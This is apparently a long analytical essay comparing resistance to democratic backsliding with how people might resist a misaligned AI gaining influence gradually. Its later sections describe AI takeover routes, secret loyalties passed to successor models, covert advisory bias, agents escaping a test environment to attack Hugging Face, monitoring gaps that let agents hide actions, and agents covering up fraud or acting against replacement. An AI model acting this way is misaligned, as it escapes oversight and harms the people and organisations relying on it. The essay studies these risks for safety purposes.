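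The V-Dem Institute's brief adds that leaders who fail to destroy democracy have typically made a serious mistake, such as mismanaging the economy or allowing corruption at the top. Corruption probably rallies opposition well because a leader's supporters can be angry about it without changing their politics. If so, a cautious and honest power-grabber would be harder to oppose.

All three countries had further trouble within a decade. Benin's democracy broke down within a few years. Ecuador's later recovery ended in 2022, and Nord and colleagues now list it as a potential decliner under President Daniel Noboa, who has responded to organized crime with harsh measures. South Korea began a second decline in 2019. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Parliament voted it down within hours and then impeached him, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025.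 The declaration gave Yoon's opponents a coup-like event to react to, which Park's opponents had lacked.

### What went wrong in Venezuela and Turkey

Opponents in Venezuela and Turkey also protested, formed alliances and won some elections. Panzano and Tomini summarize two comparative studies that attribute the opponents' failure partly to their methods.

Laura Gamboa compared Venezuela with Colombia and concluded that opponents of a gradual power grab do better when they work through parliament, courts and elections than when they go outside them. In Venezuela, opponents of President Hugo Chávez repeatedly went outside them. Military officers removed him in April 2002, but he was back within two days. A strike that began that December shut down much of the oil industry for two months, and the government dismissed about 18,000 oil workers. In 2005 the main opposition parties boycotted the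 parliamentary election, which left Chávez's supporters with every seat. Each attempt gave him a reason to remove people who could have checked him, or an opportunity to replace them.

Venezuela's oil strikers had rare skills, and oil paid for most of what the state did, but Chávez accepted the damage and rebuilt the oil company with people who were loyal to him. This counts against the idea that withdrawing cooperation works because a government can't do without certain people. Chávez also had much less reason to compromise than Israel's government did, because the strikers demanded that he leave office. Israel's general strike lasted less than a day and demanded the suspension of a bill.

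Matthew Cleary and Aykut Öztürk compared Turkey, Venezuela and Thailand, where democracy broke down, with Bolivia and Ecuador, where it survived. They stress the opposition's decision to keep taking part in parliament and elections. According to the V-Dem Institute, their study also shows that irregular attempts to remove a leader are the most likely to end in breakdown.

Soldiers attempted a coup in Turkey in July 2016, and Brownlee and Miao, in *Why Democracies Survive*, describe how President Erdoğan exploited it. He declared a state of emergency, and the authorities dismissed thousands of judges and tens of thousands of other public employees. The main opposition parties suffered from the coup even though they had condemned it on the night it happened, because opponents can't control everyone who shares their dislike of a leader.

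The argument about methods seems right, but cause and effect are hard to separate. Opponents may turn to coups and boycotts because they already see the lawful routes closing. The success stories also look weaker now. Bolivia's democracy later broke down by V-Dem's measure, though it soon recovered.

Lawful methods often failed too. Venezuela's opposition won a supermajority in parliament in December 2015, but the outgoing parliament quickly filled the Supreme Tribunal with new judges, who blocked nearly everything the new parliament did. In 2023 six Turkish opposition parties agreed on one candidate for president, and he lost to Erdoğan by 48% to 52%. Both oppositions united and contested an election, but Venezuela lacked a court that could defend the winners, and Turkey's opposition lacked fair access to television. Polish state television was also biased, but large private broadcasters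 there still criticized the government.

### How often democracy comes back, and for how long

The V-Dem Institute finds that since 1994, democracy has returned in a U-turn after 54% of breakdowns. Recovering after a breakdown is more common than avoiding one. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) found 44 turnarounds between 1900 and 2022 that had begun in democracies, and in 39 of them democracy broke down first.

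The definition has a five-year limit because a decline and a recovery further apart than that are probably separate events. For example, Ghana's democratization from 1992 had little to do with undoing the coup of 1981. By this definition, the paper finds 98 turnarounds in 65 countries. Turnarounds followed 48% of all declines since 1900 and 70% of those in the last 30 years.

These percentages are less hopeful than they sound, because they include countries that were never democratic. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) point out in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* that 36 of the 68 turnarounds that returned a country to roughly its earlier level of democracy began and ended in autocracy. A dictatorship that becomes harsher and then relaxes can count as a U-turn.

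Bianchi and colleagues therefore looked only at countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back, and asked whether each kept its regained level of democracy for five years. Before 1994, 81.8% kept it. Since then, only Mali and Malawi have done so, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

They list 21 recoveries since 1994, but they give two successes as 10.5%, which implies a total of 19. Five of the 21 ended in 2022, the last year of the data, so it was too early to tell whether they would last. Without those five, the success rate would be two out of 16, or 12.5%, which is only slightly better.

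The test is strict, though, because a recovery counts as failed if the electoral score drops by more than 0.05 within five years. A country that climbed back to 0.70 and then slipped to 0.64 would fail even though it was still a democracy. The comparison with earlier decades is also shaky, because the older turnarounds include countries like the Netherlands, which regained its democracy when the German occupation ended. Unlike an occupier's officials, who leave with him, judges appointed by an elected party stay after it loses power.

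Poland and Brazil aren't in the count because their democracies never broke down and Poland's government changed only in 2023. Their prospects may therefore be better than the count suggests. But the three reasons Bianchi and colleagues give for short recoveries apply to countries like them too.

- People and laws from the previous government remain. New leaders can remove them slowly by lawful means or quickly by doubtful ones, as Poland's fight over its Constitutional Tribunal showed.
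- Alliances for democracy include politicians who mainly want power. Sirisena led such an alliance in Sri Lanka three years before his own power grab.
- Western governments spend less money and effort on supporting democracy abroad, while Russia, China and others offer aid without asking for it.

The most recent V-Dem data partly support both sides. Nord and colleagues' 2026 report finds 18 countries becoming more democratic, ten of them in U-turns. Five of the ten (Botswana, Brazil, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland) turned around before democracy broke down. An ordinary election in 2024 ended almost six decades of rule by one party in Botswana. Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia recovered after a breakdown, but Zambia's new government is already undoing rights and institutions again. Benin's improvement is very small and hasn't restored democracy, and Thailand has been an autocracy throughout.

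Ecuador, the Maldives and Tunisia also dropped off the list of U-turns in the same report. Tunisia's apparent recovery consisted largely of elections that President Kaïs Saïed held after his 2021 self-coup and that most parties boycotted. Panzano and Tomini count the United States in Trump's first term among the successes of the "rebel alliance", but its liberal score fell by 0.218 in his second term, one of the fastest declines on record.

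### Hungary and the ten-year pattern

Timing seems to matter a great deal. The V-Dem Institute found that in successful recoveries, opponents halted the decline after about four years on average and reversed it after about six. It found no democracy, except possibly Bolivia, that had regained its earlier level after declining for more than ten years.

One reason to act early is that later resistance can avert less of the harm, as in the worked example of ten steps. But leaders who last ten years may have been stronger or more popular from the start, in which case their opponents wouldn't necessarily have won by acting sooner.

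Hungary had such a leader in Viktor Orbán, whose party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote in 2010 and 68% of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution without any other party. Fidesz adopted a new constitution the next year, enlarged the Constitutional Court and changed the election rules. Poland's Law and Justice never had a majority that large, which is probably the most important difference between the two countries. Hungary's liberal score has fallen by 0.451 since 2009, the largest drop among countries now in decline that hadn't been democratizing shortly before. V-Dem has classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018.

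The Hungarian opposition brought together several of the conditions that had worked elsewhere, but late. Six parties ran a joint list in 2022, after twelve years of Fidesz government, and won about 34% of the vote to Fidesz's 54%. The V-Dem Institute's brief cites some evidence that opposition alliances work best when parties form them early in a democratic decline. By 2022, the opposition had already lost two parliamentary elections under Fidesz's election rules, in 2014 and 2018, and most of the media outside the large cities supported Fidesz.

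Hungary's parliamentary election of April 2026 is a harder test of the ten-year pattern than Poland's in 2023, because Orbán had governed for sixteen years and Law and Justice for eight. The counts above don't include it, because V-Dem's scores stop at the end of 2025. Removing a party from office isn't enough to break the pattern, which concerns how democratic a country becomes afterwards.

That depends heavily on the size of the winner's majority. With two-thirds of the seats, a new Hungarian government could lawfully change the constitution and replace Fidesz's long-term appointments, which Poland's coalition couldn't do. But it would also have the same unchecked power that Fidesz used in 2010. With a smaller majority, it would face much the same obstacles as Donald Tusk. It would take several more years of scores to show whether Hungary had returned to close to its 2009 level.

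## Whether refusing to cooperate would work against an AI

Strikers in Israel and military commanders in Brazil had leverage because the person in power needed them and couldn't replace them in time. Benjamin Netanyahu's government couldn't train new pilots in a month, and Jair Bolsonaro had no second army to call on when the army's commander refused. A misaligned AI that gained influence gradually would also depend on people, at least at first. But AI is a substitute for people's work, so it would need fewer people as they gave it more work.

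### Whom an AI would need, and for how long

An AI runs on computers that people own, power and repair. It also needs people to sign contracts, issue permits and defend its role when others want to reduce it. The times in this table are rough guesses.

| People | What stops if they refuse | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre and power workers | The computers at their site | Hours or days |
| Chip makers | New and replacement computers | Months or years, because existing chips keep working |
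| Company officers | Contracts, payments and hiring | Days or weeks |
| Officials | Permits, public contracts and enforcement | Weeks or months |
| Persuaded allies | Political protection | The next vote or board meeting |

Only a few firms can make the most advanced chips, but their refusal to supply an AI would mainly stop it from growing, and the AI would keep the work it already had. Data-centre workers could shut down their own site the same day, but an AI with copies in several countries would carry on elsewhere.

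Most of these people would also never receive an order they could refuse. Bolsonaro showed his commanders a draft decree, so they knew what he was asking of them. An AI would need a technician only to keep the cooling running as usual, on machines that may also serve banks and hospitals. To refuse, she would have to stop doing her ordinary job because of a suspicion.

People would probably keep physical jobs longest. Software can take over a purchasing officer's work as soon as her employer allows it, but replacing an electrician takes a robot that can reach the fuse box, and somebody has to build, deliver and maintain the robot.

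### A hundred posts

Suppose an organisation has 100 essential posts and stops working if more than ten are empty, and 30% of its human staff refuse to go on. If people fill every post, the refusals leave 30 posts empty and the organisation stops. If AI fills 70 of the posts, only nine of the 30 remaining people refuse, and the organisation keeps running.

| Posts that AI fills | Posts that people fill | Empty posts if 30% of the people refuse | Share of the people who must refuse to stop the organisation |
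|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | 11% |
| 40 | 60 | 18 | 18% |
| 60 | 40 | 12 | 28% |
| 70 | 30 | 9 | 37% |
| 80 | 20 | 6 | 55% |
| 90 | 10 | 3 | Even all of them are too few |

Stopping the organisation takes eleven refusers however many posts AI fills, but each post AI fills leaves fewer staff who could refuse. If 30% of the remaining staff refuse, there are too few refusers once AI holds about 67 posts. Refusal may stop working sooner, because it is only worthwhile if enough others refuse too. If 30 staff remain and they expect nine to walk out, they can work out that the walkout will fail, so most of the nine will probably stay at their desks.

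The refusers in the example are also spread evenly. If management first automates the posts of the 30 people who would have refused, nobody left would refuse, and the leverage is gone once AI fills only those 30 posts. Management could do this without intending to remove resistance, since a department that often quarrels with it is tempting to automate.

On the other hand, one refuser can stop everything if she holds a post that nobody else can fill. If three of the remaining posts are like that, and each holder independently refuses with a probability of 30%, the chance that at least one refuses is about 66%. With five such posts, it is 83%. A few irreplaceable people could therefore keep much of the leverage that the staff as a whole had lost. But an employer has good reasons to train stand-ins for these people, if only in case they fall ill. And people who seem irreplaceable sometimes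 aren't, as Venezuela's oil workers found when Hugo Chávez dismissed them.

The same arithmetic applies to removing the AI. Once it holds 11 posts, switching it off stops the organisation unless people are ready to step in. Between 11 and about 66 AI posts, the organisation would stop if the AI were switched off or if 30% of its people refused to cooperate. Above that, it could keep running through such a refusal but still couldn't switch off the AI. An organisation with AI in 70 posts would need 60 trained people in reserve to remove it safely, and has probably let most of them go. Even without any threat from the AI, its users would be reluctant to act against it because their own work would stop.

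### Why the transfer is hard to measure

It is hard to judge how close a real organisation is to these limits, because the share of work that AI does isn't the same as the share of posts it fills. If AI writes most of a software company's code, an engineer who checks the code can still refuse to approve it. But if one engineer now checks what ten used to write, nine people have lost the chance to refuse, and the share of code written by AI wouldn't show that.

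AI developers will probably stop needing most of their staff before other employers do, because they get the newest systems first. Unfortunately, their staff are among the people best placed to recognise a misaligned AI.

### Rulers who no longer need anyone's consent

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the substitution argument about human leaders who use AI, not about an AI with aims of its own. The paper points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. AI systems that obeyed one person could take over all three kinds of work. Strikes and civil disobedience might then fail because AI would do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could even replace the people who had helped him take power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise warns that a dictator could build an automated army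 and police force to put down uprisings.

In Brazil, Bolsonaro needed General Freire Gomes because soldiers took orders from the general. If the army had consisted mostly of machines that obeyed the president, Bolsonaro could have used it even though the general refused. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same worry about nuclear weapons, where human control was necessary to avoid a world war, and asks whether military AI can leave room for human disobedience.

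Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also consider secret loyalties. A company's chief executive could have AI systems build successors that appear to serve the law but serve him, and those successors could pass the loyalty on to the systems they design. Soldiers and civil servants who used such a system would not know there was anything to refuse.

One objection is that a ruler can't count on a machine's loyalty. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that "machine loyalty" isn't loyalty in the human sense, because an AI lacks the feelings that make people keep faith or fear prison. It predicts that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure, since the AI may break the law or undermine the regime, while the workers it displaces grow disaffected. The point about control is sound, but it offers citizens little comfort. A ruler needs his machines to obey reliably, not to feel affection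 for him. If they don't obey, power may pass to them rather than back to the people he dismissed.

In the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter suggests that a human takeover could be the lesser evil if it ended the race that makes an AI takeover likely. The reply is that a coup leader would have to trust his AI systems with seizing power. He couldn't easily use people to check on them, because most people would oppose his plan. This would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself, perhaps keeping him as a figurehead for a while. The reply seems right, and it also applies to employers who replace staff with AI, because the people who might have refused an order are often the same people who would have checked the AI's work.

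### Losing leverage without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control without a coup, a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a coordinated attempt by AI to gain power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and take part in civic life. As AI becomes better and cheaper, each organisation replaces people to keep up with its rivals. A government that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to listen to them. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, which could make handing over further decisions seem normal. Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse.

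Competition explains why nobody refuses early, when refusal would still work. A firm that keeps people in jobs AI could do has higher costs, and it gains little if its rivals automate anyway. Companies face the same coordination problem as the citizens in the example of 100 opponents.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, objects to several steps of the gradual disempowerment argument. He argues that people who lose their wages could still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. They would still decide what to buy, which would limit how far culture could turn against them. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would hold formal power and want to keep it. Because the process is gradual, people could study problems as they appeared and respond with AI's help. Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of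 the story either require misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in control. He guesses that everyone losing power even though AI is aligned is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Defenders of the paper answer that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. People who can still work won't starve if they lose their savings, but people who live entirely on investments have no labour to withhold if the state stops protecting their property. Formal power can also become ceremonial, as in Britain, where officials do many things in the king's name but he decides very few of them. Sceptics reply that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI resisted and were beheaded, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. The history supports the sceptics on this point, because people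 with formal power usually notice when somebody is taking it and fight back, although the kings still lost.

They also disagree about whether good AI advisers would solve the coordination problem. According to a reply from the paper's side in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, even a fully aligned AI representative for every person might not be enough. The reply gives the example of several small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to make binding threats first. The reply expresses uncertainty about whether collective problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

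Much of this dispute applies only if AI is aligned. Davidson's optimism relies on truthful AI advisers and on AI that invests people's money in their interest, and he accepts that the pressures become much more worrying without them. Those on Kulveit and colleagues' side of the debate add that gradual disempowerment matters partly because it makes an AI takeover more likely. So even if aligned AI would leave some people in charge, handing work to AI could remove a defence against misaligned AI.

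None of this shows that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power alone doesn't prove disempowerment would last, and that anyone who predicts it would has to explain why the available means of correction fail. The 100-post example shows how one of them, refusal at work, could fail. Voters, courts and owners could still act even if employees had no leverage left.

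### People would resist, but perhaps too late

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for describing how each loss of control leads to the next, but not how losses provoke opposition. He expects AI to cause serious social conflict. Many of the workers it threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the workers displaced by earlier technologies. In 2023, for example, the Writers Guild of America struck partly to demand rules on the use of AI.

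He is probably right that people would resist, but resisting wouldn't necessarily give them leverage. His historical examples are the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. He accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Workers whom a machine has already replaced can't pressure an employer by striking, so they have to vote, protest or break the machine. The American writers, by contrast, struck while studios still needed them to write scripts. If most people become alarmed about AI only when they lose their jobs, they will be angriest just after they have lost the power to strike, their strongest means of applying pressure.

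Jedlička also expects the opposition to face opponents. Employees of AI companies, their suppliers and others who earn their living from the industry could form an "AI-loyalist" bloc that defends further dependence on AI. In a gradual power grab by an AI, these people would support it much as a ruling party's voters and appointees support an elected leader.

### Allies can change sides

If an AI relies on human allies, those allies can defect. Several of Bolsonaro's allies dropped him after his defeat, and people who defend an AI because it pays them may likewise drop it when someone offers more or when defending it becomes embarrassing. Some will also have seen contracts, messages or payments that outsiders haven't, so a single defector could do more damage to the AI than many strikers.

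But allies can defect only if they know they have taken a side. A mayor who praises an AI system because it shortened the queues at the town hall may never learn that it has other aims. Her support would be sincere, and she would have no plot to reveal. An AI that had persuaded thousands of people separately could also succeed without some of them, whereas a few defections could defeat Mahinda Rajapaksa, who needed 113 votes in Sri Lanka's parliament. Defection is therefore a bigger danger to an AI that depends on a few well-informed helpers, such as a chief executive who shields it from audits.

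Physical supply chains give people a more dependable advantage. They need miners, drivers, engineers and customs officers in many countries, and no single employer can automate all of them. Jedlička expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds because their laws and institutions differ. A country that adopted AI slowly would still have people in jobs that others had automated, and might be able to withhold parts or materials. It would lose trade by doing so, though, and parts already delivered would keep working.

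### Other AI systems might refuse too

Once AI fills 70 of the 100 posts, refusal by AI systems matters more than refusal by people. Copies of a model tend to behave alike. If all 70 are copies of one misaligned model, probably none will refuse, but if they are copies of a different model that objects to what it is asked to do, all 70 could refuse at once. A strike by people would be much more gradual because each worker decides for herself.

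*Avalon-M1* (2026) tested this kind of refusal in simulations with groups of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), at successive points in a model's training. At every point, at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. Agents also kept refusing to join an attack when other agents, planted in the simulation, pressed them to. In 300 runs with 2,400 agents, none took control from a committee of humans, although at each point between 88% and 98% considered it in their reasoning.

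Reporting was much less stable than refusal. The share of engineers who also told the regulator about the doctored report fell from 68% to between 36% and 38% as training went on, then climbed back to 68%. In scenarios about a takeover and a cyberattack, a similar decline didn't reverse. Reporting matters because whoever assigned the work can give it to another system if one refuses, and people may learn of the problem only if an agent reports it. These were also simulations, and agents might behave differently when the work and the people are real.

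Other evidence is less encouraging. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports AI agents that explicitly covered up fraud and violent crime. It also describes a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gave models a fictional company's emails, from which they could learn that the company planned to replace them. Such research has shown that agents can act against their company's interests and against human safety. AI agents can also join forces as well as refuse. In July 2026, hundreds of agents from OpenAI, another AI developer, together attacked the company Hugging Face.

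Developers could try to make reporting more dependable. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that AI agents should be free to report wrongdoing and that developers should perhaps require them to. It takes whistleblowing to mean that an insider with privileged access tells an outside body able to put things right. An AI agent may have excellent access, since it can read every file it works on. But a misaligned system might control the channel through which others report, and too many false alarms would lead people to ignore real ones.

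### When the leverage would fade

The leverage would fade at different times in different kinds of work. It would probably go first where people work on a screen and one employer can reassign the work overnight, as with much of what AI developers do. It would last longest in power stations, ports and chip factories. At some point between the two, company officers and officials might keep the legal right to say no but lose the ability to judge what they were approving. For example, if an official signs 500 AI-drafted permits a day, her signature is still necessary, but she is unlikely to withhold it.

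In an organisation, the number of trained people in reserve who could take over from AI matters more than the number of posts AI fills. An employer could check whether it has enough of these people by running for a day without AI and counting the tasks that nobody could do.

But keeping a reserve costs money every year, and rivals that don't keep one can charge less. Armed forces face similar pressure, since a general who insists on human operators may fear that the enemy's machines will be faster. For this reason, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. Companies would need a similar agreement, or a law, while enough people still held jobs for a refusal to be effective.

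## Whether people would notice an AI's gains and have an institution to act through

To restrict an AI, voters, courts or owners would have to notice that it was gaining influence and roughly agree on the facts. They would also need an event to rally around and a body with the authority to decide. Sri Lanka's president created most of these conditions himself by signing one proclamation, but an AI might never do anything similar.

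### Seeing many small gains as one plan

Israelis learned of Yariv Levin's whole plan on the evening he announced it. In Poland the steps came over eight years, but people always knew which party was taking them. A misaligned AI could be harder to recognise as a single actor. Companies may sell products built on the same model under different names, and their users may not know that one system is advising them all.

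Each user might also see too little to notice a pattern. Suppose 50 organisations each ask an AI adviser to choose between two equally good options 100 times a year, and one option each time gives AI a larger role. An unbiased adviser would recommend that option about 50 times a year, and a slightly biased one 55 times. No single organisation would notice the bias, because an unbiased adviser would reach 55 or more by chance in about 18% of years. If all 50 pooled their records, they would find 2,750 such recommendations instead of the expected 2,500. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a billion times.

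So somebody would have to collect confidential records from many organisations, some of them competitors, before anyone had shown a reason to. Even if they found a bias, it wouldn't prove that the model had a plan, because the model might have picked up a preference for automation from its training data, or the options that favour AI might really be better. Voters face a similar problem when they can't tell an honest reformer from a closet autocrat.

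Because copies of a model are alike, investigators who test one copy would learn something about all of them, an advantage they lack with human conspirators. This helps less if the model behaves differently when tested, or if the influence is spread across several models from different developers.

Even plainly unauthorised conduct by an AI can take time to trace. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. California alleges that by mid-November OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control but had told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

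Two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. The company has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Most of them presumably knew only about their own case, if they knew at all. Advice that slowly shifts decisions in an AI's favour would leave even less evidence, since it wouldn't involve a break-in.

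### How far AI can change what people believe

Opponents also need to agree roughly on what has happened, which would be harder if an AI could persuade many of them otherwise. The best evidence on this is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held almost 19,000 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about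 eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It answered almost at once with about 294 words, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims they heard was almost unrelated to whether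 they thought their partner had made things up.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for it. The AI increased donations by 21 pence on average and the canvassers by about 7.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the proposals again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

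One conversation therefore wouldn't shift a whole public for long. If the lasting parts of each conversation's effect added up, seven conversations would leave a lasting shift about as large as the immediate effect of one, but nobody has tested whether they do. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI may also have trouble reaching people, because it is hard to get 14 minutes of attention from someone who isn't being paid for it. Their human persuaders were strangers, and an AI might do worse against a friend or a family doctor. In a real dispute, other people and other AI systems would also be arguing the other side.

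An AI might not need to persuade a whole public, though, and persuading a small, well-chosen group seems a more realistic danger. If a company's board meets on Thursday to decide whether to cut back an AI system, the persuasion only has to last until then. The paper mentions the people who audit AI systems as another possible target.

Private conversations could also weaken common knowledge without changing many opinions. Everyone received the same broadcasts from Polish state television, so observers could record them and measure their bias. If an AI gives a mayor one account of an incident and a union leader another, neither knows what the other heard. The experiments measured individual opinions, so they can't show whether a group would still agree on basic facts after months of such conversations. But AI might help people agree. Earlier studies that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found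 that chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them.

### What followed the July break-in

The attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing to a rallying event in the 2026 record. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws. The agents escaped the test environment, and about 700 of them took part in an attack that lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the solutions to the test. Nothing suggests they were trying to gain lasting power over anyone, so the episode is better evidence of how people respond to a loss of control than of how an AI would take power.

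OpenAI called it a "warning shot", tightened its security and paused some training for two weeks in August. On 20 September, a research model in training got limited access to the internet. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the training run continued for another two hours. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October.

Public officials also reacted quickly. By early August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). In September, senators from both parties demanded information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). One of them, the Republican Josh Hawley, sent 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A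 Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026).

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI). The companies promised internal controls, teams to check them, outside auditors and board committees to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026)). On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that the companies would hire an auditor by the end of the year and aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027 (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

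### Did incidents move people more than trends did?

Employees of AI companies who worried about the pace of development also published a letter in 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to placing the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. But Amodei wrote two months after the break-in, so the trend alone can't explain the response to his essay.

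Slow change had prompted some official action before July. Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI over harms to ChatGPT's users (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for reviewing the most advanced models before release. Crowell & Moring interprets the order as a response to the models' growing cybersecurity risks (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

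Still, the break-in seems to have drawn more of a response, and from more directions. Officials can act more easily on an incident, because it has a date and a victim and may have broken a law. Even a minor one can be useful to them. In October, Jay Clayton, who heads Trump's AI task force, was asked about agents that compromise websites. He said Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications during tests, and gave this as a reason to consider requiring companies to report incidents (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)).

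In November 2026, a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage around the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia strengthened an existing push to restrict chip exports, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Within weeks, the leaders of both parties in the US House supported adding restrictions to the annual defence bill.

Voters fit this pattern less well. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that 56% of respondents to an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote in the congressional elections of 3 November. But in a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, only 1% named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share of any option (Mills (2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The two results are compatible if many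 people care about AI but care more about prices. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the same Newsweek event that voters weren't angry about any one specific thing but felt that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control.

The side that opposed development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on restricting data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, call the buildings one of the only tangible signs of AI development. A data centre is easy to see, a local vote has a fixed date, and the result can stop or delay construction. But people also opposed the buildings because of electricity prices, and developers may build elsewhere. If an AI gained influence over a ministry or a bank, there would be no building for neighbours to see and vote against.

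The incidents of 2026 therefore had a clearer effect on officials and companies than on voters. This is a problem if a misaligned AI is careful enough to avoid such incidents. Clayton's task force is working on incident reports, and a new AI caucus in the House plans to respond rapidly when systems malfunction. Neither would have much to respond to if an AI gained influence by giving popular advice. The FRONTIER Act, a revised bill that Lau and colleagues describe, comes closer to addressing a gradual trend, because it would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new ones.

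People may still get useful warnings from less careful systems. The July break-in brought scrutiny to the whole industry, including companies whose agents were not involved. But if incidents become routine and most do little damage, people may stop reacting to them.

### Who could decide at the end of 2026

An AI has no election to lose, but several bodies could still restrict one.

| Body | What it could do | Main weakness |
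|---|---|---|
| The company that runs the AI | Switch off its own model, for any reason | It loses income, and rivals carry on |
| US Commerce Department | Bar foreign nationals from using a model | The power concerns exports, not what a model is trying to do |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Demand documents and testimony, and act against unfair or deceptive practices | Lawful influence may be neither |
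| State attorneys general | Ask a court for orders and penalties | Slow, and they have to prove a violation |
| European Commission | Fine the provider of a general-purpose model, or have it withdraw the model | Covers only the EU market |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to allowing a general shutdown decision. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to call on a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission needs grounds, such as a breach of the Act or a serious risk across the EU, and it may be hard to show that an AI's slow gains in influence are either.

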